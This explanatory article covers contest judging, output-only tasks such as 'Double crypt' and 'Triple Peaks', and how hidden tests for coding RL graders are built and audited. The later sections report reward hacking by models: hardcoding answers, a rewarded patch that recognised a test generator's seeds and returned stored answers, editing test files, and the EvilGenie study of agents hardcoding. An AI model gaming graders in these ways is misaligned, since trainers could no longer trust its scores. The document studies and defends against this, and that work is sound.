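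The IOI warned its 2025 contestants about a similar problem. Recent versions of GCC may use excessive resources when a program creates a dynamic structure, such as a `vector`, with a large constant size, and compilation may fail. Contestants can run into this without trying to build a compile-time table, just by reserving enough space for the largest input.

### Checking the source code directly

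According to Kattis' *Changelog* (2025), version 2025-09 of the problem package format now lets problem authors include a static validator, a program that receives the contestant's source code as input.

*Managing Code Evolution* (Andersson, Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), a bachelor's thesis written with Kattis, describes a static validator that gives a verdict based on the source code, in addition to the usual check of the output. Its example is a task to print "hello world" without using the letter h anywhere in the program, a rule that a judge couldn't enforce by checking only the output.

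An author could also use a static validator against tables. The central part might look like this:

```python
import re

def looks_like_table(source):
    strings = re.findall(r'"[^"\n]*"', source)
    numbers = re.findall(r"\b\d+\b", source)
    longest = max(map(len, strings), default=0)
    return longest > 1000 or len(numbers) > 500
```

This function would reject the list of 10,000 answers because it contains too many numbers, and the 30,000-byte checkpoint table because its string is too long. It would accept the sieve and the compile-time program, which contains no table until the compiler has run.

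Contestants who knew about the check could easily avoid it by splitting the checkpoint table into 31 strings of fewer than 1,000 characters each, or by using the 400-byte version. Lowering the thresholds would catch some of these programs, but also honest ones that contain a long list of constants for another reason.

A hidden style check also raises a question of fairness, because an ICPC team whose correct program failed it would get 20 penalty minutes without knowing what to fix. The rule about the letter h avoids this because contestants can read it in the problem and check their code before submitting. A ban on precomputed tables is much harder to write as a rule contestants can check, since the problem's author would have to say how many stored constants make a table. A limit in bytes is cruder, but contestants can check it by looking at the file size.

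## Setting output-only tasks, where a table of answers is the solution

A source-length limit makes sense only if the judges want an algorithm, but in an output-only task they want the answers themselves. Contestants receive the inputs during the contest, work out the answers by any means they like and upload one output file per input. The judge checks these files, so contestants don't need to submit a program.

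The IOI first set an output-only task, Tom Verhoeff's "Double crypt", in July 2001 in Tampere, Finland. Nummenmaa and colleagues remark that contestants didn't have to submit a program but in practice needed one to earn more than a few points. Contestants could also see the format on a demonstration server, in an easier task about packing up to 17 boxes into two sleighs.

### Finding two keys in "Double crypt"

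The task uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles a 128-bit block using a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the process, but without it, no known method is much faster than trying every key.

In "Double crypt", contestants get a message and the result of encrypting it with one key and then again with a second key. They have to find both keys. To make this feasible, Verhoeff set all but the first few hexadecimal digits of each key to zero. The ten input files have between one and five unknown digits per key, each with 16 possible values.

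Contestants also got a library of encryption and decryption functions to use in their own programs and an interactive tool for encrypting or decrypting one block at a time.

The obvious method is to try every pair of keys. Each key has five unknown digits, so there are 16^5 = 1,048,576 possibilities for each key and about 1.1 trillion pairs. The competition computers could do about half a million encryptions a second, so trying all the pairs would have taken 25 days, and the contest lasted only five hours.

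The fast method encrypts the message with every possible first key and stores the results. It then decrypts the final block with every possible second key and looks for each result among the stored ones. A match gives both keys, because encrypting the message with the first key and decrypting the final block with the second produce the same intermediate block.

```python
middle = {}
for k1 in possible_keys:
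    middle[encrypt(message, k1)] = k1
for k2 in possible_keys:
    block = decrypt(final, k2)
    if block in middle:
        print(middle[block], k2)
```

In the first input file, each key has one unknown digit. Encrypting the message with key A gives the same block as decrypting the final block with key 7, so the keys start with A and 7. A false match is extremely unlikely because there are 2^128 different blocks.

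This "meet-in-the-middle" attack takes about a million encryptions and a million decryptions instead of a trillion encryptions. It is also why encrypting twice adds so little security in practice. The attack makes two n-bit keys only about as strong as one key of n + 1 bits, rather than one of 2n bits.

The following times assume half a million encryptions a second and decryption at half that speed, as on the competition computers:

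| Input files | Unknown digits per key | Pairs of keys | Trying every pair | Meeting in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 256 | Under a second | Under a second |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 65,536 | Under a second | Under a second |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | 4.3 billion | Up to 2.4 hours | Under a second |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 5 | 1.1 trillion | Up to 25 days | About 6 seconds |

A contestant could solve the first two files without programming. File 1 was the example in the problem statement, which included the answer. File 2 took at most 16 encryptions and 16 decryptions with the interactive tool. File 3 needed up to 512 such steps and file 8 about two million, so from file 3 on contestants had to write a program, even though nobody would judge it.

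### Why stored answers are legitimate here

A "Double crypt" submission is a table of answers to ten specific inputs. If the judges replaced the keys with new random ones, it would fail on every file. In an ordinary task, the author of a program that worked only on the test inputs could be disqualified.

The hidden tests of an ordinary task are only a sample of the allowed inputs, but the problem statement for "Double crypt" requires contestants to find the keys to ten particular messages. A solution has no other inputs to handle, so checking it on fresh tests would replace the task with a different one.

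The IOI ban on reverse engineering the test data has no purpose here either, because the organisers hand over that data themselves.

A problem's author therefore has to specify the task type for the judge. The Kattis problem package format provides the `submit-answer` type, in which a submission consists of answers to the test cases instead of a program. An author can't combine it with the interactive type, because a contestant can't write out an interaction with the judge in advance. The type also has to be clear to contestants and to any language model being trained on such problems.

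### What the author has to get right

Contestants can study the inputs for hours, so the author has to assume that they will notice any weakness. In "Double crypt", files 3 and 9 had the same solution, and contestants could spot the connection by comparing the two files. File 9 nominally had five unknown digits per key, but the last three of each were zeros. Anyone who had solved file 3 could copy the answer instead of searching through a trillion key pairs.

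Verhoeff noted this one in his comments on the test data. He also avoided keys that a contestant might hit early by luck, such as two identical keys or keys with an obvious pattern. He couldn't exclude all lucky guesses, because he didn't know what order contestants would try the keys in. In two files he deliberately put one key at the very end of the range, where a program with a faulty loop might miss it.

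Slow methods are harder to exclude from an output-only task than from an ordinary one. Files 5, 6 and 7 contained the same message, so a contestant could encrypt it once with each pair of keys and compare the result with all three final blocks. A program that tried the first keys in ascending order would have finished all three files in about an hour and a half. With the four easiest files and the copied answer for file 9, a contestant could solve eight of the ten files without the clever method, which only files 8 and 10 required.

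The answers must also be hard to look up. Counting the ways to place 13 queens on a board would be a poor output-only task wherever contestants can search the internet, because the number is in reference works. Random keys can't be looked up, but contestants can still get them from each other. Each "Double crypt" file had exactly one solution, so contestants who solved it independently would submit the same keys, and comparing their files would not reveal copying.

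The author then needs a checker that can handle any output file, since contestants may have typed theirs by hand or assembled it from the results of several programs. Verhoeff wrote a program to check the format, a simple checker and a more robust one, and tested the system on dozens of output files with odd contents. To check an answer, the checker only had to encrypt the message with the two submitted keys and compare the result with the final block.

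Verhoeff's checker only had to test whether a pair of keys was right. In many later output-only tasks, contestants submit the best solution they can find, and the checker has to measure how good it is. In Nowruz, from 2017, contestants designed a maze with as many dead ends as possible, and in Broken Line, from 2019, they drew a line through given points with as few segments as possible. The task's author also has to decide what deserves full marks, which means finding a very good solution before the contest.

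### Tasks that mix programs and output files

Until 2024, each IOI task was either a programming task or an output-only task. Since 2025, the IOI rules have made this distinction for each subtask, so one task can contain both kinds of subtask.

The change seems to have caused little debate among the organisers. IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record that Zsolt Németh of the host country's scientific committee listed it among the "relatively minor changes" and that delegations approved the rules with no votes against. On Codeforces, hieudxm compared the old and new wording and asked who had come up with the idea and why, but none of the replies explained it. One commenter had seen a mixed task in the practice contest and liked being able to submit either code or an output file.

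The 2026 *Contest Rules* of eJOI, the European olympiad for younger pupils, still contain the old rule that each task must be entirely one kind or the other.

An IOI contestant can upload one C++ program, any number of output files (at most one per output-only subtask), or both together. The IOI grading rules for 2025 determine what the judge then uses:

| The submission contains | Programming subtask | Output-only subtask |
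|---|---|---|
| Only a program | The program | The program's output |
| Only an output file for this subtask | No points | The output file |
| A program and an output file for this subtask | The program | The output file |

The output file takes priority, even if the program would have produced a better answer. This does the contestant little harm, because they can resubmit the program without the file and keep the better score.

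The IOI kept this rule in 2026. That year's task packages included empty, correctly named placeholder files for use with a submission script. A contestant who accidentally uploaded one would presumably get no points for that subtask in that submission, even if their program could solve it.

When the judge runs a program for an output-only subtask, the usual time and memory limits apply. A contestant whose program needs an hour has to run it on their own workstation and upload the output.

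### "Triple Peaks"

*Triple Peaks*, a mixed task by Kamil Dębowski from the first contest day of IOI 2025, concerns a row of mountain peaks, one unit apart, whose heights are whole numbers. Three peaks form a "mythical" triple if their heights are the same three numbers, in any order, as the distances between them. For example, three neighbouring peaks are 1, 1 and 2 apart, so they form a mythical triple if two have height 1 and the other has height 2.

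The first part was an ordinary programming problem worth 70 points. The program had to count the mythical triples among up to 200,000 peaks, and the judge ran it on hidden tests.

The second part was worth 30 points and turned the question around. In each of six output-only subtasks, contestants had to design a row of at most M peaks with at least K mythical triples. The problem statement gave all six pairs of M and K. A row with T triples earned

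$$5 \times \min\left(1, \tfrac{T}{K}\right)$$

points, and an invalid row earned none.

A simple design is to repeat the heights 1, 1, 2 along the whole row. Any three neighbours then include two 1s and a 2, so they form a mythical triple, and no other triples do. A row of M peaks therefore has M − 2 of them. This is what the design would have scored:

| Subtask | Most peaks allowed (M) | Triples for full marks (K) | Triples in the simple design | Points out of 5 |
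|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | 30 | 18 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 500 | 2,000 | 498 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 4,998 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 700,000 | 29,998 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 99,998 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 200,000 | 12,000,000 | 199,998 | 0.08 |

A contestant can find this pattern with pencil and paper, and partial scoring gives it about 5.3 of the 30 points. Most of the points require designs in which peaks far apart also form triples. Trying every row is infeasible even in the smallest subtask, because 20 peaks with 19 possible heights each can form about 4 × 10^25 rows.

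To judge the second part, the checker must count the triples in a row of up to 200,000 peaks, which is the problem in the first part. A contestant who had solved the first part could score their own designs locally, without using any of their 50 submissions.

Contestants could submit the simple design as six text files or as one short function:

```cpp
std::vector<int> construct_range(int M, int K) {
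    std::vector<int> H(M);
    for (int i = 0; i < M; i++)
        H[i] = (i % 3 == 2) ? 2 : 1;
    return H;
}
```

Suppose a contestant then ran a search program for an hour and found a better row of 20 peaks. They could upload it as a file, or add a line to their function so that it returns those 20 stored heights when M is 20. That line is a valid solution here because the problem statement says that M is 20 in that subtask, although a line that recognises one particular test would be highly suspicious in a programming subtask.

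A stored row of 200,000 peaks would exceed the 50 KiB source-length limit in the contest rules. As a text file it could take up to 1.4 megabytes, just under the 1.5-megabyte limit that the organisers announced after the practice session. According to the IOI minutes, the larger limit applied to "source and output files", which conflicts with the written rules for C++ programs. The limit in the 2026 rules is still 50 KiB.

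The second task on the second day of the 2026 olympiad was also output-only. In *IOI 2026*, the Swiss team's account of the contest (Zhong, 2026), a contestant describes a fairly easy solution worth about 80 points. An off-by-one error for odd values of a number k reduced the score to about 40, and the contestant found it annoying to fix.

### Downloading hidden inputs at the last moment

Meta's Hacker Cup, which started in 2011, uses a format between the two. Contestants write a program on their own computer and test it on the samples. They then open the real input file, which starts a six-minute timer. Before time runs out, they must run the program and upload its output and source code.

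Google Code Jam used a similar format from 2008 to 2017. Most problems had a small input, with a limit of four minutes, and a large one, with a limit of eight. Contestants who got the small input wrong could try again, but they received a new file, so a table of answers to the old one would not have helped. Everyone had only one attempt at the large input and learned the result after the round. In 2018, Google switched to running contestants' programs on its own servers, and in 2023 it ended the contest.

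The inputs in these contests are hidden until the contestant opens them, so the program has to be general, or nearly so. Once the file is open, only the short time window keeps the problem from becoming an output-only task. With five hours, a contestant could look at the file, solve the awkward cases by hand and leave a slow program running for the rest.

"Double crypt" shows how much difference this makes. Under a six-minute limit on the computers of 2001, trying every pair of keys would have solved files 1 to 4, and file 9 for a contestant who noticed the connection, but not files 5, 6 or 7. A meet-in-the-middle search would have solved all ten files in about 20 seconds.

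The time window doesn't prevent contestants from looking up answers when a problem has only a few short inputs. If the prime-counting problem had only 20 values of n, a contestant could look up each answer online in 15 seconds and finish in five minutes. Problem setters have to include enough cases, or make them large enough, that nobody can look up all the answers in time.

It also tests speed much less strictly than an ordinary time limit does. Six minutes is 180 times as long as two seconds, and contestants can split the cases among several processors.

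A source-length limit doesn't restrict precomputed tables here either, because contestants run their programs at home and can read a table from a separate file. If the task is to count the primes up to n, for n up to a billion, a contestant could use the full 5-gigabyte list of answers, which no contest judge would accept as source code. The list would still have to cover every allowed n, because the contestant must prepare it before seeing the input.

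### What the format gains and loses

The strongest reason to set an output-only task is that some interesting problems need a lot of computation. A normal judge can give each program only a few seconds per test, because it has to run thousands of submissions. In an output-only task, the computation runs on the contestants' computers instead. The IOI adds up the running time of all of a program's threads, so using several processor cores at once gives no advantage in a programming subtask. Running time isn't measured for an output file, so a contestant in 2025 could keep all 14 cores of the workstation busy for hours while thinking about another task.

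The format also suits optimisation problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. The author only needs a way to score solutions, and contestants can keep improving theirs until the contest ends. They can use a different method for each input or change a result by hand. The score depends only on the result, so small differences in running time can't affect it, as they can for a program close to the time limit. If contestants upload only output files, the judge also avoids the security risks of running their code.

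But the output files don't show how a contestant got the answers. Someone with eight correct files in "Double crypt" could have written a good algorithm with a bug, or combined a slow search with careful reading of the inputs. An author who wants to know whether contestants can write an efficient program should use hidden tests and a time limit instead.

A contestant may also spend an hour editing one output file by hand to gain a fraction of a point, which takes more patience than programming skill. Task authors can reduce this by making the inputs too large to work through by hand, as most are in "Triple Peaks", though contestants then have less to gain from looking closely at each one.

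Unequal computing power matters little at the IOI, where everyone has the same workstation and may not use any other machine, but it can decide the result of an online contest. With about 120 of the computers used at the 2001 IOI, a contestant could have tried all trillion pairs of keys for one "Double crypt" file within the five hours, without thinking of a meet-in-the-middle search.

Mixed tasks avoid some of these problems. In "Triple Peaks", 70 of the 100 points required a program that was correct and fast on hidden tests, so nobody could get a high score through patience or processor time alone. The other 30 were for good designs, however the contestant found them.

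## Building the hidden tests of a coding RL grader

Like a contest judge, a coding RL grader needs hidden tests for ordinary problems, but people who train models rarely have the official ones. Codeforces shows only part of each large test, and AtCoder no longer publishes new tests. Problem statements and correct programs are much easier to collect. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the missing tests one of the main bottlenecks in building training sets for code.

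Researchers therefore generate their own tests, but the early ones were poor. CodeContests, which DeepMind published in 2022 with its AlphaCode model, made new inputs by randomly altering existing ones. The altered inputs often break the rules in the problem statement, for example by adding a loop to a network that must not have one. For another training set, TACO, a language model wrote the inputs directly, which works only for small inputs because a model can't generate a million numbers one by one.

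*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a slow program that random tests miss. The program must add up the distances from every point of a tree to its root, and it walks from each point to the root separately. In a random tree with 100,000 points, a typical walk has about 12 steps, so the program finishes after roughly a million steps. It needs 5 billion if the tree is one long chain, but random tests would never reveal this, however many the grader used.

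In training, a weak test set can reward the wrong program strongly. A common method has the model write several programs for the same problem and compares their rewards. Each program's "advantage" determines how much more or less likely the model becomes to write something similar:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

Suppose all eight programs are wrong, but one passes. It gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so its advantage is +2.6 and theirs is −0.4. If four had passed, each would have got only +1, so a wrong program is reinforced most when it is the only one to pass. If the tests instead reject all eight even though some are correct, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

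### True positive and true negative rates

A test set can reject correct programs or accept wrong ones, so researchers measure both its true positive rate (the share of correct programs it accepts) and its true negative rate (the share of wrong programs it rejects).

In a hypothetical set of 200 programs for counting primes up to n, where n is at most 10,000, 100 are correct and 100 are wrong. Sixty of the wrong programs print stored sample answers. The other 40 are sieves with `<` mistyped for `<=`, which fail only when n is the square of a prime. Thirty percent of the correct programs and 30% of the mistyped sieves crash if n is above 10,000.

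| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random values, none the square of a prime | 100 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| The same values and n = 25 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| The same values and n = 10,001, which is invalid | 70 | 72 | 70% | 72% |
| A broken checker that rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |

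The invalid test raises the true negative rate from 60% to 72% without detecting the mistyped `<`, because 12 faulty sieves crash on it for the same reason as 30 correct programs. A true negative rate therefore means little without the true positive rate. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written graders, adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, so a grader that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

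A test set with low error rates can still give most of its rewards to wrong programs if correct programs are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. If half of 1,000 programs are correct, it accepts 500 correct and 50 wrong ones, so 91% of the rewards go to correct programs. If only 50 are correct, it accepts 50 correct and 95 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong programs.

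He and colleagues measured precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, on programs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On the hardest problems, only 18% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed the researchers' own tests. On the easiest problems, both sets of tests had a precision of 95% or more.

### Automating the problem setter

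Newer pipelines use language models for the jobs that contest judges divide among themselves. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, one model-based agent reads the problem statement and writes a test generator, along with about 20 commands that should cover small, large and special inputs. A second agent writes the input validator. When the validator rejects an input, the first agent uses the error message to correct the generator. A third agent writes the checker, and a known correct program produces the expected answers.

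They applied this to CodeContests and kept 11,690 of its 13,610 problems, dropping interactive problems and those without a correct program, among others. The new validators accepted only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests.

Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems on both the old and new tests, which took more than 300 million program runs on 25,000 processor cores. They counted the problems whose rates were above a given threshold instead of averaging the rates. With the old tests, more than 4,000 problems had a true positive rate of 10% or less, so a model could hardly earn a reward on them. With an average of 98 new tests per problem, nearly twice as many problems had both rates above the threshold. With only 25 new tests per problem, the increase was still more than 80%.

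HardTests, a dataset by He and colleagues, covers 26,600 problems from 13 sites. It has validators and, for a quarter of the problems, custom checkers. Like careful contest judges, He and colleagues compare multiple solutions. They run up to eight human-written programs and keep the tests only if two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For problems with answers such as "yes" and "no", they use a separate input generator for each answer so that the tests cover a mix of answers. The model calls cost $0.23 per problem, or about $6,100 for a set of this size.

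### Aiming at likely mistakes

HardTests also copies the judges' habit of writing wrong solutions. The model describes several flawed programs, works out when each would fail or run too long, and writes a generator for each case. These aimed tests made a large difference. He and colleagues compared test sets on 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, using programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Tests | Precision | True positive rate |
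|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 52% | 86% |
| TACO | 61% | 79% |
| HardTests, only inputs written directly by the model | 42% | 92% |
| HardTests, with inputs from random generators added | 65% | 92% |
| HardTests, with aimed inputs added as well | 79% | 92% |

HardTests had a smaller advantage over TACO on programs by the stronger model GPT-4o, with a precision of 93% against 88%. On human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems, TACO's precision was slightly higher (81% against 79%), though it wrongly rejected far more correct programs. The HardTests paper suggests that weaker programmers more often write programs that are logically correct but too slow, which large tests catch. Slowness explained 30% of the models' failures and 15% of the human ones.

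The test generator in *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists all the small inputs where feasible, then adds random and extreme inputs, and finally adds inputs meant to slow down inefficient algorithms. Listing all the small inputs would catch the mistyped sieve even if nobody had anticipated the mistake, because n = 4 and n = 9 are small.

The pipeline also tests the judging programs. The model writes three candidate validators, and the pipeline keeps the one that performs best on 10 valid inputs and 30 almost valid ones. For interactive problems, the model puts small mistakes into a correct solution, such as `<` for `<=`, and the pipeline selects the judge program that catches the most mistakes.

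Zhou and colleagues compared their tests with four earlier sets on 7,538 shared problems, using 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct. AutoCode's verdicts matched the official ones 91.1% of the time, and no earlier set exceeded 81.0%. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with programs written by language models, agreement was 98.7%. The researchers could not run the earlier methods on these problems, and they used a newer model to write the tests, so the rise from 91.1% to 98.7% doesn't measure an improvement in the method.

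### Automating the hacker

All these tests target mistakes that a person or model expected. A Codeforces hacker instead reads an actual program to find its mistakes. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this step, whereas Codehacks collects human hacks.

Their agent first tries to break the validator and checker, and repairs them if it succeeds. It then studies a target program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected weaknesses, and writes a generator for a full-size attack. A special module constructs inputs that defeat common fingerprint functions. An attack counts under the same conditions as a hack on Codeforces. The reference solution always provides the expected answer.

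Shi and colleagues used models to attack programs that a training set's tests had accepted but the official judge had rejected. DeepSeek V3.2, the best model they tried, broke 65% of these programs, compared with 24% when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

They added the hacks to the CodeContests+ tests for 2,000 problems. On the 1,000 problems with a single correct output, the true negative rate rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, while the true positive rate barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.9%. On the other 1,000, which needed custom checkers, the true negative rate rose from 84% to 96%. But the agent had aimed its hacks at the kind of incorrect programs that the true negative rate measures, so the improvement may be smaller for programs it never attacked.

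### Why the published rates disagree

Zhou et al. and Shi et al. both measured the four older test sets on human submissions but got very different results. The second pair of columns covers only Shi et al.'s 1,000 problems with a single correct output.

| Test set | True positive rate (Zhou) | True negative rate (Zhou) | True positive rate (Shi) | True negative rate (Shi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
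| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 96.5% | 83.7% |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | – | – |
| CodeContests+ with hacks | – | – | 95.9% | 96.3% |

CodeContests has the highest true negative rate of the four older sets in one comparison and the lowest in the other. The most likely reason is that Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs before measuring. In the unfiltered set, these inputs make many programs fail, both correct and incorrect, as n = 10,001 did in the prime-counting example. The effect was small in Shi and colleagues' own data, where removing invalid inputs lowered the true negative rate from 82.18% to 82.08%.

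Filtering probably doesn't explain everything, since their validators accepted 99.66% of the CodeContests+ inputs. The problems also differed, and some of those in Zhou and colleagues' comparison may need custom checkers. So the two figures of 96.3% don't show that AutoCode and CodeHacker are equally good at rejecting wrong programs. The HardTests precision figures don't belong in either pair of columns, because precision depends on how many of the programs were correct.

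Both comparisons also treat the official verdict as the truth. In August, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked that assumption by giving coding agents the statement and one correct program for each of 106 AtCoder problems and asking them for tests. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs among 20,375 that AtCoder had accepted, or 2.9%, and five agents together exposed 906. A perfect test set would reject these programs, but the comparisons would count those rejections as errors and lower its true positive rate by a few points. Official tests still did slightly better on programs already known to be wrong, catching 93.6% of them, while the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2%.

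In a more even comparison, Xie and colleagues had the same language model generate tests in several ways for 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. With 50 inputs per problem, their agent caught 95% of 63 wrong programs, the CodeContests+ method caught 81% and simple random generation caught 45%. The 63 programs are those that at least one method caught, so the true rates are lower if any wrong program passed every method's tests.

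### Effects on trained models

Three of the four pipelines come with a training experiment in which the model's reward depends on passing every test. The results are given as the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

| Experiment | Before training | After training with older tests | After training with newer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
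| He and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, 105 problems | 38.5% | 37.0% (TACO) | 39.4% (HardTests) |
| Shi and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, 287 problems | 42.5% | 43.9% (CodeContests+) | 46.7% (with hacks) |
| Wang and colleagues: a 32B model, medium problems | – | 78.6% (CodeContests) | 81.2% (CodeContests+) |
| Wang and colleagues: the same model, hard problems | – | 32.9% (CodeContests) | 34.0% (CodeContests+) |

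The newer tests gave the better result every time, but by small margins. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the two trained models differed by eight problems out of 287, which could be chance. HardTests' advantage is clearer when the model gets ten attempts at each problem. The model trained with HardTests solved 65% of the 105 problems at least once, compared with 57% for the model trained with TACO's tests.

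However, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an experiment on simple Python exercises in which leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 points. Perhaps weak tests do little harm when the model can already solve most of the problems properly, since correct programs then earn most of the rewards. The published experiments differ too much from one another to show whether this is right.

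### Eight hundred attempts on the same tests

An IOI contestant may submit up to 50 programs per task. If a model in training writes 8 programs (rollouts) each time a problem comes up, and the problem comes up 100 times, the grader scores 800 programs on the same hidden tests. This reuse is heavy but possible in a long run. With 2,000 problems and 32 problems per training step, going through every problem 100 times would take 6,250 steps.

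The extra attempts make lucky passes more common. Take the earlier example of yes/no tests and programs that guess at random:

| | 50 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one pass, 5 tests | About 80% | Almost certain, with 25 passes expected |
| Chance of at least one pass, 20 tests | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 1,300 |

A chance of 1 in 1,300 is negligible for one problem, but a training set with 10,000 such problems would produce about eight lucky passes. Each would probably be the only success in its group and so get the large advantage of +2.6.

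A model in training usually can't probe the grader as a contestant does, because it doesn't see earlier verdicts and training only makes rewarded programs more likely. A pass-or-fail reward also carries at most one bit, so 800 rewards reveal at most 800 bits about the tests, less than half of the 1,730 bits that 50 IOI submissions could reveal in the earlier example.

Rewarding the share of tests passed would weaken this protection. With 20 tests there are 21 possible rewards, and the limit rises to about 3,500 bits. More importantly, each stored answer that happens to be right would raise the reward by a twentieth, so training could build up a table one entry at a time. If the model has to pass every test, 19 correct entries earn no reward, as in an IOI subtask.

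### Drawing new tests

The grader can also replace its random tests between visits. This is easy with the CodeContests+ generators, because Wang and colleagues calculate the random seed from the text of the command. Adding a meaningless label changes the seed, and repeating the same command reproduces the same test on any computer:

```
gen -max_n 10000
gen -max_n 10000 visit2
```

For the prime-counting problem with 20 random tests, new seeds would have these effects over 100 visits:

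| Program | Same tests at every visit | New tests at every visit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sieve | Passes every time | Passes every time |
| Table of answers to the first 20 tests | Passes every time | Passes once |
| Sieve with the mistyped `<` | 95% chance of passing every time, 5% chance of failing every time | Passes about 95 times |
| The same sieve, if n = 25 is always among the tests | Fails every time | Fails every time |

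A grader therefore needs random tests that change, so that precomputed answers stop working, as well as fixed, targeted tests that catch the faulty sieve. Rajan found a patch in a software-repair agent's training data that recognised the seeds of the test's random generator and returned answers from a table. The patch was rewarded, which is a practical reason to change the seeds.

All eight programs in a group should be run on the same tests, because the advantage depends on how their rewards compare. If each had its own set, a faulty sieve could score higher than another just because its test numbers were easier.

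Making new tests takes computing time but no further calls to a language model, since the generator already exists. With 25 tests, scoring eight programs takes 200 runs. A new set of tests adds 125 runs, or about 60%: 25 of the generator, 25 of the validator and, with three reference solutions, 75 to compute and compare the answers. For 100 visits to each of the 11,690 problems in CodeContests+, this comes to 146 million extra runs, about half as many as Wang and colleagues needed to measure their tests. Changing the tests only at every tenth visit would reduce the overhead to about 6%, and a table of answers fitted to one set would then work for at most ten visits.

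We don't know whether this improves the trained model. The experiments above compare older tests with newer ones, and none compares fixed tests with changing ones.

### Adding hacks during training

A model's mistakes change as it learns, so tests written to catch its earlier mistakes may miss new ones. One remedy is to run an automated hacker against rewarded programs and add each successful hack to the tests, as Codeforces does with uphacks.

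But every added test can be wrong, and one wrong test is enough to reject every correct program for its problem. Experts checked a random sample of 600 of the CodeHacker hacks and found no invalid ones, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.5%. If errors were independent and each problem accumulated 50 hacks, 22% of the problems could have at least one wrong test.

Errors in the reference solution are especially harmful. If the reference gives a wrong answer to a new test, correct programs get no reward on any later visit to that problem, and only a program with the same bug can pass. Xie and colleagues had to withdraw 125 of their accusations against accepted programs, 123 of them on a single problem, because the answer their eight references agreed on was wrong. A larger group of accepted programs outvoted those references. Using more than one reference is clearly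 worthwhile, though eight may be excessive. With a single reference, they would have confirmed only 92.5% of their 589 findings, while three were enough to confirm all of them.

Invalid inputs were more common. The five agents had also flagged as wrong 1,094 programs that failed only on inputs the problem statement forbids, more than the 906 that remained. Rewarding a hacking agent for every failure encourages it to produce such inputs. *Solvita* (2026), a system for solving contest problems, therefore rewards its hacking agent for the share of inputs that are valid as well as the share that break the program.

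The validator may be wrong too. Shi and colleagues found one that rejected a value of 0, which the statement allowed, so no test could include it. Another accepted networks with almost 2 million friendships when the statement's limit was 100,000, so a correct program could run out of time. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) requires a machine-checked proof that each generator produces only valid inputs. Each of its 1,006 problems has a formal specification reviewed by experts, which most training sets lack.

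Hidden tests are easier to build for contest problems, because the statement gives exact limits and the reference solution can calculate the answer to any valid input. In software repair, a test usually contains its own expected result. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model failed on the official fix. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes graders automatically, accepted only 45% of the reference solutions to tasks in which an agent works at the command line.

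In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues train one model both to solve problems and to write tests that break its own recent programs. A test earns credit only if the reference solution agrees with its answer. These hacks don't affect the programs' rewards, which still come from the original, fixed tests. At the end, the model writes several programs and selects the one that passes the most of its invented tests. For a 7B model, this raised the share of TACO problems solved from 24% to 35%.

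A wrong hack therefore can't penalise a correct program during training. But the method also leaves the gaps in the fixed tests open, because the model practises only on programs that fail at least one of them. It never practises on wrong programs that pass them all, where hacks would be most useful.

A grader can close these gaps more safely by adding hacks in batches between training runs. Before the grader adds a test, the validator must accept it, several reference solutions must produce the same answer, and programs already known to be correct must pass it. If the reference solutions disagree on a small input, a brute-force program can determine the right answer, as in a contest. This takes minutes per problem rather than seconds, and the hacker works only on programs that have earned a reward. The tests also stay the same throughout a run, so a falling score can't be the result of harder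 tests.

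## Recognising hardcoded answers in programs written by models

A grader's score shows whether a program passed, but not whether the model hardcoded the answers. People who train models want to know because rewarding hardcoded answers teaches the model to hardcode more, whereas an ordinary bug only means the model needs more practice. Researchers call any way of earning reward without doing the intended task "reward hacking". Hardcoding is one form, and editing the test files is another.

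### Held-out tests and model judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how often coding agents hardcode answers in a setup that makes it easy. The researchers gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench to these agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. For each problem, the agent got a folder with the problem, most of its tests and a script to run them. When a test failed, the script printed the input and the expected answer. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

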